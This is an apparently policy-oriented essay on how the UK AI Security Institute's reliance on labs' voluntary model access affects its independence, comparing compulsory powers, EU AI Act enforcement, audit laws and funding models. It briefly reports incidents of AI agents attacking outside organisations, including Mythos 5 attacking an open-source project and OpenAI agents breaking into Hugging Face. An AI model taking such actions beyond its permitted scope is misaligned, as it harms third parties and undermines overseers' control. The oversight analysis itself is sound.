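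Anthropic has sought such help elsewhere in government. *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes its work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons stockpile. The work produced a classifier to identify dangerous nuclear content in conversations with Claude, and Anthropic had already put it to use.

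The institutes also test labs' models for free, but the saving matters little to a leading lab. Ten specialists on £100,000 a year would cost about £333,000 for four months, which such a lab could easily afford. Finding skilled attackers is harder than paying them, and a lab cannot simply buy the judgement of a tester who works for someone else.

Labs also gain good standing with governments. OpenAI wrote that outside analysis "builds accountability and trust" in its systems, and it linked stronger safeguards to wider adoption of AI. A company that wants government contracts or a say in future rules would rather have officials see it as a partner than distrust it.

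But the labs need AISI much less than AISI needs them. AISI is one of several skilled testers that OpenAI uses, but if OpenAI stopped sharing models, AISI would lose access to one of the few companies at the frontier and part of the reason ministers give for funding the institute.

### Close ties and the loss of access

After a request from the White House in September 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only, so AISI did not receive it despite its ties with the company. A year earlier, Anthropic had written of keeping daily communication channels open with the institutes during critical phases of their work. AISI had also found flaws that Anthropic thought serious enough to justify a redesign.

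The labs' reasons for working with governments help explain this. An American lab can get secret knowledge about weapons and cyber-attacks from American agencies, so it would lose little of that knowledge if it stopped working with AISI. Labs also want good standing with governments, but this worked against AISI because the government they had most reason to please was asking them to hold their models back.

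Defenders could fairly answer that the episode is weak evidence of what the labs wanted. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have asked for the restriction, and a lab that valued AISI highly might still have obeyed the White House. But losing access leaves a tester in the same position whether or not the lab regrets it.

Ties between the two governments did better. In an article published in August, weeks before the request became public, Bradley called the British institute's partnership with the US government "very robust" and attributed this to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. That assessment looked badly wrong in September but somewhat more accurate in October, when the White House relented. Neither LBC nor NDTV Profit reported that the labs had pressed for AISI's return.

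AISI's usefulness may still have helped Narayan's lobbying, since a minister can more easily argue for an institute that other governments respect. But Narayan may have other priorities next time.

### Tests that need no permission

Without pre-release access, the AI Security Institute (AISI) could still test models after launch. It said in 2024 that it regularly evaluates publicly available models. Its testers could sign up for a new commercial model on launch day and warn users about any problems, though testing a finished product has limits. According to eWeek, the main loss would be the period before launch, when a lab can change its safeguards before anyone depends on the model.

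Open-weight models give AISI better access than most labs do, because its testers can examine the models' internal workings. In July 2026, AISI measured open models as four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Testing an open model therefore shows roughly what the leading labs could do half a year ago. The results come too late to warn anyone about the leading closed model, but they show what criminals can now run unmonitored on their own computers.

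AISI has also used open models to study safeguards. In October 2026 it published a study of AI models that work with proteins, whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. The filtering worked and did little harm to the models' legitimate abilities, but further training could undo some of the protection. A lab that openly releases such a model cannot stop AISI from testing it in this way.

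Other projects don't need unreleased models either. AISI has studied what 177,000 tools for AI agents are used for, whether chatbots misinform voters, and whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask. Some of this work concerns AI's everyday effects, which a tester preoccupied with the next launch can easily neglect. The government also has its own computer systems to protect, and according to NDTV Profit, two official pilots used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities.

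Incident investigations still depend partly on the labs. AISI could examine why Mythos 5 attacked an open-source project because the attack happened during AISI's own tests, so it had the records. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR and Redwood had to ask OpenAI for transcripts. Without the lab's cooperation, an investigator could use evidence from the victim's computers to establish what the agents did, but would struggle to learn the reasoning behind it.

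AISI can pay others to do research, and through the Alignment Project, a funding consortium, it has supported 60 projects on making AI systems behave as their operators intend, with up to £27 million from all the partners. It can also help to write standards without the labs' cooperation, though labs can ignore them. In October it published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need.

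In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri made the most complete proposal for AISI's next role. They want it to help build a British assurance industry, firms that check AI systems for the organisations that use them. AISI's testing software, Inspect, could become the common tool, which would lower costs for new firms. AISI could also help define what a company must be able to do before it tests AI for a power grid or another critical service. The national accreditation body would then certify companies that met the requirements.

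They also want AISI to take on research that neither superpower is well placed to lead, including ways to verify claims about AI and to trace an agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it. An institute that belongs to neither the United States nor China might find it easier to act as an honest broker. However, they warn against spreading its technical staff too thinly and advise against turning it into a research funder. AISI already funds some research through grants, so this advice is best read as a limit on how far that role should grow.

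The proposal would make AISI less dependent on labs but could make it dependent on the success of the British assurance industry. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a government estimate that this industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. If ministers began to judge AISI by the industry's growth, it might hesitate to report that a British testing company had done poor work. Some of those companies also test models for labs, so labs could regain influence over AISI through them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that the new role would need a deliberate political decision to widen AISI's mandate.

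These alternatives matter even if AISI never has to rely on them, because they reduce how much it would lose if a lab withdrew access. In the earlier example, a tester valued access at 100 and would publish a finding worth 10 only if it estimated the risk of exclusion at below 10%. That assumed it would have nothing left after losing access. If its other work is worth 40, it would lose only 60 and could accept a risk of up to about 17%. If its other work is worth 70, it could accept a risk of up to about 33%.

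Without voluntary access, AISI could still do useful work, but most of it would come too late to change a launch. It could not test an unfinished safeguard, compare a model with and without its protections, or study a system that a lab uses internally and never sells. The September 2025 repairs depended on this kind of access.

### Conditions for the defence

Voluntary testing is worth defending if its findings change labs' decisions. The best current evidence that they do concerns safeguards. The evidence would be much stronger if AISI could show that a particular finding had led a lab to hold back a model, limit who could use it, or add a protection before launch. A count of the serious flaws still unfixed when each model launched would also show whether labs wait for repairs or launch on schedule and fix the flaws later.

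Voluntary access could also help AISI influence government decisions. AISI might persuade ministers to strengthen hospital networks against a new kind of attack, and pre-release access could give the hospitals a few weeks' head start, even if the lab ignored every recommendation. Defenders of voluntary testing could emphasize this benefit more, because it doesn't depend on the lab's cooperation after it hands over the model.

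The tester must also be able to withstand losing access, or the fear of exclusion will shape its work. AISI is in a good financial position because the science department (DSIT) has allocated it £240 million within a four-year research budget, and no lab can cancel that funding. It is more exposed politically, because ministers have so often presented early access as its main achievement. In July 2026, DSIT published a list of the ten principal risks it had faced at the end of March. The list included geopolitical conditions, rated "unlikely", but not the loss of access to AI models. The White House's request became public ten weeks later.

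Ministers could decide in advance what AISI would do if a lab or a foreign government shut it out. The plan might be to move its testers to open-weight models and incident work for six months while keeping its budget unchanged. A lab that knew of the plan would have less leverage over AISI, whose staff could write a harsh report without wondering whether their jobs depended on the lab's response.

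Finally, the credit that testing gives to labs must not do more harm than the repairs do good. The main danger is that ministers feel reassured and put off a law. Suppose repairs lower a model's chance of causing a serious incident from 4% to 3%, while a law would lower it by two percentage points. Testing would then do net harm only if it made the law more than 50 percentage points less likely. If the repairs lowered the risk by only 0.2 points, a 10-point drop in the law's chances would cancel that benefit. Nobody has good estimates of these quantities. The British evidence suggests that testing has had only a small effect on the chances of a law, so the defence probably meets this condition unless the repairs do almost nothing.

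## Compulsory access and independent funding as remedies

Parliament could give AISI a legal right to test models, so that it no longer depends on labs' consent. Governments could also stop labs from choosing and paying the people who examine them. Taxpayers already fund AISI, so this second reform matters mainly for the private evaluators now working inside labs.

### The case for powers to compel and block

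In May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute called for AISI and other regulators to have legal powers to demand models, training data and documentation, and to block releases that looked too unsafe. It had spoken to dozens of people who work on AI evaluation. Britain could require firms to provide this access as a condition of operating in its market of nearly 70 million people, but it has limited legal power over foreign firms that stay out of that market.

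The institute worried that a lab could sell a version of a model that AISI had not tested, and that testers who know nothing about the training data would struggle to spot unexpected abilities. A right to see documents and to repeat tests could solve both problems.

The institute argued for a power to block releases by comparing AI with medicines. A drug regulator can insist on informative trials because it can refuse approval, while a voluntary tester has to accept what the company offers. The institute concluded that testing is "only meaningful" with approval powers behind it. That goes too far, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both repaired safeguards after AISI's tests without any legal order. But no lab is publicly known to have delayed a launch because of AISI, and a power to block releases could change that.

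Giving AISI the power to block releases would also increase the risk of capture, because a lab that stood to lose hundreds of millions of pounds from a delayed launch would have much more reason to lobby ministers or contest AISI's methods. Separating the tester from the body that decides on releases would reduce this risk. MLex reported that the dedicated regulator the institute called for in July 2026 could also set conditions for release and intervene after harm.

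A right of access alone would give AISI more freedom to criticise. In the earlier invented example, a tester valued access at 100 and would publish a finding worth 10 only if it thought the risk of losing that access was below 10%. Suppose a law guaranteed access worth 80, and the other 20 came from help that is hard to compel, such as frank explanations from a lab's engineers. The tester could then accept a risk of up to 50% of losing that help.

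### The European Union's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to demand information and access from providers of general-purpose models, order them to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

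Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model only to check whether the provider is complying with the law, if the provider's documents leave this unclear, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. It must first consult a board of member states.

Once the European Commission decides to evaluate a model, its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to ask for everything a lab's employees can see, including source code and model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). It can set a deadline and a minimum connection speed, which would deal with the rate limits that outside testers complained about to Axios. It can also order the lab to switch off logging so that the company cannot see which questions the testers ask. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market while it investigates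 an apparent breach.

The AI Office has used these powers cautiously. The European Commission described technical talks with providers as "a first tool of choice" even after August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, calls the Office's earlier supervision "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

In late August, the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' attacks on outside organisations, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI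 e da Anthropic*. By early December the Commission had not announced an evaluation of any model.

Four months is too short to call this deference. Requests for information normally come first, and an evaluation to check compliance is lawful only if the answers are inadequate. Campaigners and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, have nonetheless urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if needed, fines and removal from the market. Their letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), also warns that the law's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

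The Commission has already found that a duty to report does not guarantee full information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents. But ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she told journalists the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. In those cases, a legal demand for information will produce little unless someone first examines the records.

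It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and some experts think this exemption applies. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, drawing on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that a Commission official argued the law could apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market.

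If the experts are right, the AI Office may gain a legal right of access to a model later than AISI gets access by consent. AISI had no legal power to demand access when it tested Mythos in April. Providers must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the AI Office should at least learn that an unreleased model exists.

Staffing may also limit the office. In 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. AISI has more than 100 technical staff. The office can appoint outside experts, and Virkkunen told ECO and other outlets that the law already obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. The office is still deciding how to use evaluators who work inside labs. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites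 proposals for a January 2027 workshop on these evaluators' qualifications, access and publication rights.

### Audit duties in American states

Illinois has chosen private auditors instead of a government tester. Kalkar and colleagues report that a law enacted in July 2026 requires large frontier developers, starting in 2028, to undergo a yearly independent audit of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Labs will not be able to decline the audit, but unless the state assigns the auditors, they will presumably hire their own, and a lab that disliked one auditor's report could look for a more lenient auditor the next year.

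California's law of September 2026 lets a state agency certify evaluators that show expertise and independence, but does not require any developer to use one. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill before Congress, would require assessments every six months from evaluators licensed through the Commerce Department.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when firms stop choosing and paying their auditors comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013). State rules already required the most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, but each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

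The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half the plants for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to pay for a proper audit.
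- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of the plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were choosing numbers to satisfy the regulator.

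Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly at plants in the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from hiring more honest people.

The plants' emissions also fell by a modest average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. The regulator could order plants to close, so a plant far over the limit risked closure if its emissions were reported honestly.

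The researchers introduced the changes together, so their experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. For example, random assignment might achieve little without re-checks if auditors could still invent readings.

| Feature in Gujarat | AISI | Private evaluators at labs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firms do not choose the auditor | Partly: a lab cannot pick another British institute, but it can refuse AISI | No: labs choose |
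| Firms do not pay the auditor | Yes: taxpayers fund its testing | Varies: some charge labs, others rely on donations |
| Independent re-checks | No routine system is known | No routine system is known |
| Firms must admit the auditor | No | Depends on the place: the EU already obliges providers of very capable models to use outside experts, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028 |
| A regulator can act on the report | No regulator has this role before release | Depends on the law where the lab operates |

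The experiment is therefore less relevant to AISI than to private evaluators. AISI is funded by taxes, so it already has much of what the payment reform achieved. Its weakness is that labs can refuse to be tested. The Gujarat plants could not refuse audits under either system, so the experiment provides no evidence about the effects of compulsory access.

AISI could most usefully copy the re-checks. Suppose it grades 50 findings a year and softens five of them. If a separate team re-examined ten at random, there would be about a 69% chance that they included at least one softened finding. The team would need the same version of the model, which a lab might have withdrawn, or at least the full transcripts. Grades would also be harder to check than soot measurements, because two honest experts can disagree about whether a safeguard's weakness is serious.

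### Boeing and the aviation regulator

American aviation shows that a regulator with strong powers can still defer to a manufacturer. No airline can fly a new type of passenger jet in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it. Yet the FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX with a flight-control system, MCAS, that could repeatedly push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

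The FAA delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who acted on its behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 report by the House of Representatives' transport committee, cites a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of respondents in this role perceived undue pressure. It also describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure and judged the outcome catastrophic. The FAA did not know about this, although some of the Boeing employees representing it did.

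Lack of information explains only some of the FAA's failures on the Boeing 737 MAX. FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own engineers over how to protect the plane's rudder cables. After the first crash, the agency estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and the second crash followed three months later.

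An AI regulator would also be tempted to delegate, because labs employ many of the people who understand frontier models. If the AI Office relies on evaluators the labs select and results the labs report, it may not use its legal powers until after an accident. To use them well, it needs enough of its own experts to notice when a crucial test is missing. Managers who overrule those experts in a lab's favour should have to record their reasons.

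The FAA's powers still mattered after the second crash, when it grounded the MAX for 20 months and made Boeing redesign MCAS before the aircraft could return to service. AISI could publish an alarming report about a model but could not take the model off the market.

### Bank supervision at the New York Fed

Delegation was less of a problem at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervised several of the largest American banks before the 2008 financial crisis. Its own staff worked inside the banks and could demand records. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why supervision had failed.

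In confidential interviews for Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009), Fed staff described supervisors who deferred too much to banks and did not follow up problems forcefully. Supervisors wanted good relations with the banks, partly to get information more easily, even though they had a legal right to it. One interviewee reported seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

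The staff also deferred to their own bosses. They feared making mistakes, waited to learn what senior managers thought, and looked for consensus, which tended to weaken their conclusions. Beim recommended hiring people who would challenge the prevailing view, even if some turned out to be disruptive.

The advice proved hard to follow. Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 and worked as an examiner at Goldman Sachs. She lost her job after seven months and claimed that her superiors had pressed her to change a finding that Goldman lacked a proper conflict-of-interest policy. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding how deferential the supervisors had been.

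Beim's report is strong evidence that a legal right to information does not stop supervisors from wanting to be on good terms with the people who hold it. But his interviewees were looking back on a disaster, and he had no comparison group of bolder supervisors. Some of the failures may also have come from a poor understanding of risk, which many banks shared.

This matters most for embedded evaluators, whose work Anthropic has compared to that of inspectors in large banks. Even with a statutory right to enter a lab, they would meet the same engineers every day and rely on them for quick explanations. An AI tester could guard against the internal problem Beim described by letting staff attach a signed dissent to a report and sending the dissent to someone outside the management chain. The dissent would also help a later investigator tell whether a manager or a lab had asked for milder wording.

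### Lab money in public programmes and private evaluation

Taxpayers fund AISI's testing, but labs contribute to at least one of its research programmes, the Alignment Project. Anthropic was among the original backers. In February 2026 the British government announced that OpenAI would contribute £5.6 million, about a fifth of the programme's £27 million.

The money goes to outside researchers, not AISI's testers. OpenAI's contribution is less than a tenth of AISI's yearly budget, so withdrawing it would not threaten the institute. A withdrawal might still embarrass ministers who had presented the partnership as a success. AISI could limit the risk by keeping donors out of decisions about which projects to fund, and by keeping the programme's managers out of decisions about the wording of test reports.

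Private evaluators have more varied arrangements. Kalkar and colleagues distinguish evaluators that a lab invites from those it hires. METR has long refused payment from labs for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. A lab can still decide not to invite METR back, but METR has no fee to lose, whereas a hired evaluator could lose both access and income.

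Accenture has business ties to Anthropic beyond an evaluation fee. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude, so that Accenture could help its clients adopt it. Anthropic later worked with Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. A harsh report on Claude could therefore make it harder for Accenture to sell its services.

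Suppose, using invented figures, that Accenture earned £5 million from evaluating Anthropic's models and £100 million from helping clients use them. If a public fund paid the £5 million instead, Accenture would still have the larger financial interest in the models. Accounting had a similar problem in 2000, when the auditor Arthur Andersen earned slightly more from Enron for other services than for its audit. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

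No evidence has emerged that Accenture has softened a finding, and it also works with OpenAI, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic alone. The EU's rules would at least reveal such ties. When the Commission appoints an outside expert, the expert must declare their interests, and the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with the provider or other providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically exclude an expert, so the value of the rules will depend on how strictly the Commission applies them.

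Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, support private auditing but want similar safeguards. They call for auditors to disclose financial relationships, for standard contract terms that stop labs from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. They also see an urgent need for alternatives to labs paying their auditors.

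### A levy or a pooled fund

As an alternative, Kalkar and colleagues propose a law that would make AI companies pay into a common fund, with an independent administrator choosing and paying the evaluators. A lab could object to an evaluator that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it could not pick a replacement. Evaluators would earn their fees by completing agreed stages of the work, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

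The fund would hold money in reserve for repeat tests and incident investigations, and neither the labs nor the original evaluator could veto them. This is close to the Gujarat reforms, except that assignment in Gujarat was random, while the fund's administrator would match evaluators to jobs by skill. Matching by skill makes sense when only a few teams can test a model for biological risks, but it gives the administrator discretion that labs might try to influence.

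Kalkar and colleagues compare several existing ways of paying for independent scrutiny and treat credit ratings as a warning. Before 2008, a bank that could not get a top rating for its mortgage securities from one agency could go to another.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the reviewer | Main weakness for AI testing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit ratings before 2008 | The bank selling the security | The bank | Banks could shop for a lenient agency |
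| "Skilled person" reviews of British financial firms | The firm under review | The regulator or the firm | Needs a regulator with the power to order a review |
| Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content | Meta, through an irrevocable trust | Meta does not choose reviewers case by case | Relies on Meta to top up the trust |
| Proposed AI evaluation fund | AI companies, by law | An independent administrator | Does not exist yet, and needs legislation |

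The proposal's main model for collecting the money is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American public companies and charges those companies a compulsory fee. The board shows that a compulsory fee can support an overseer, but it is poor evidence for assigning evaluators centrally, because public companies still choose and pay their own auditors. The experiment in Gujarat is much better evidence for central assignment.

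A levy would do less for AISI's independence, because labs already cannot cut its funding. The main benefit would be more money. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimated in 2024 that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and suggested that industry fees might have to cover some of the cost of regulating AI. If a British regulator cost £100 million a year and five labs split that equally, each would pay £20 million.

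Fees can also create a new dependence. American drug companies have paid for part of the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992, but Congress has to renew the fees every five years, after the agency negotiates terms with the industry. The Office of Thrift Supervision had a worse problem, because banks could move to another regulator and take their fees with them. A levy for AI testing would be safer if the law fixed the rate for a long period and a lab could not lower its bill by choosing a different tester.

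A pooled fund also needs a law requiring labs to give evaluators access. If labs paid into the fund voluntarily, a lab that disliked its assigned evaluator could refuse access or stop contributing. The administrator would then have to weigh each appointment against the risk of losing a lab, much as AISI must now weigh its criticism against that risk.
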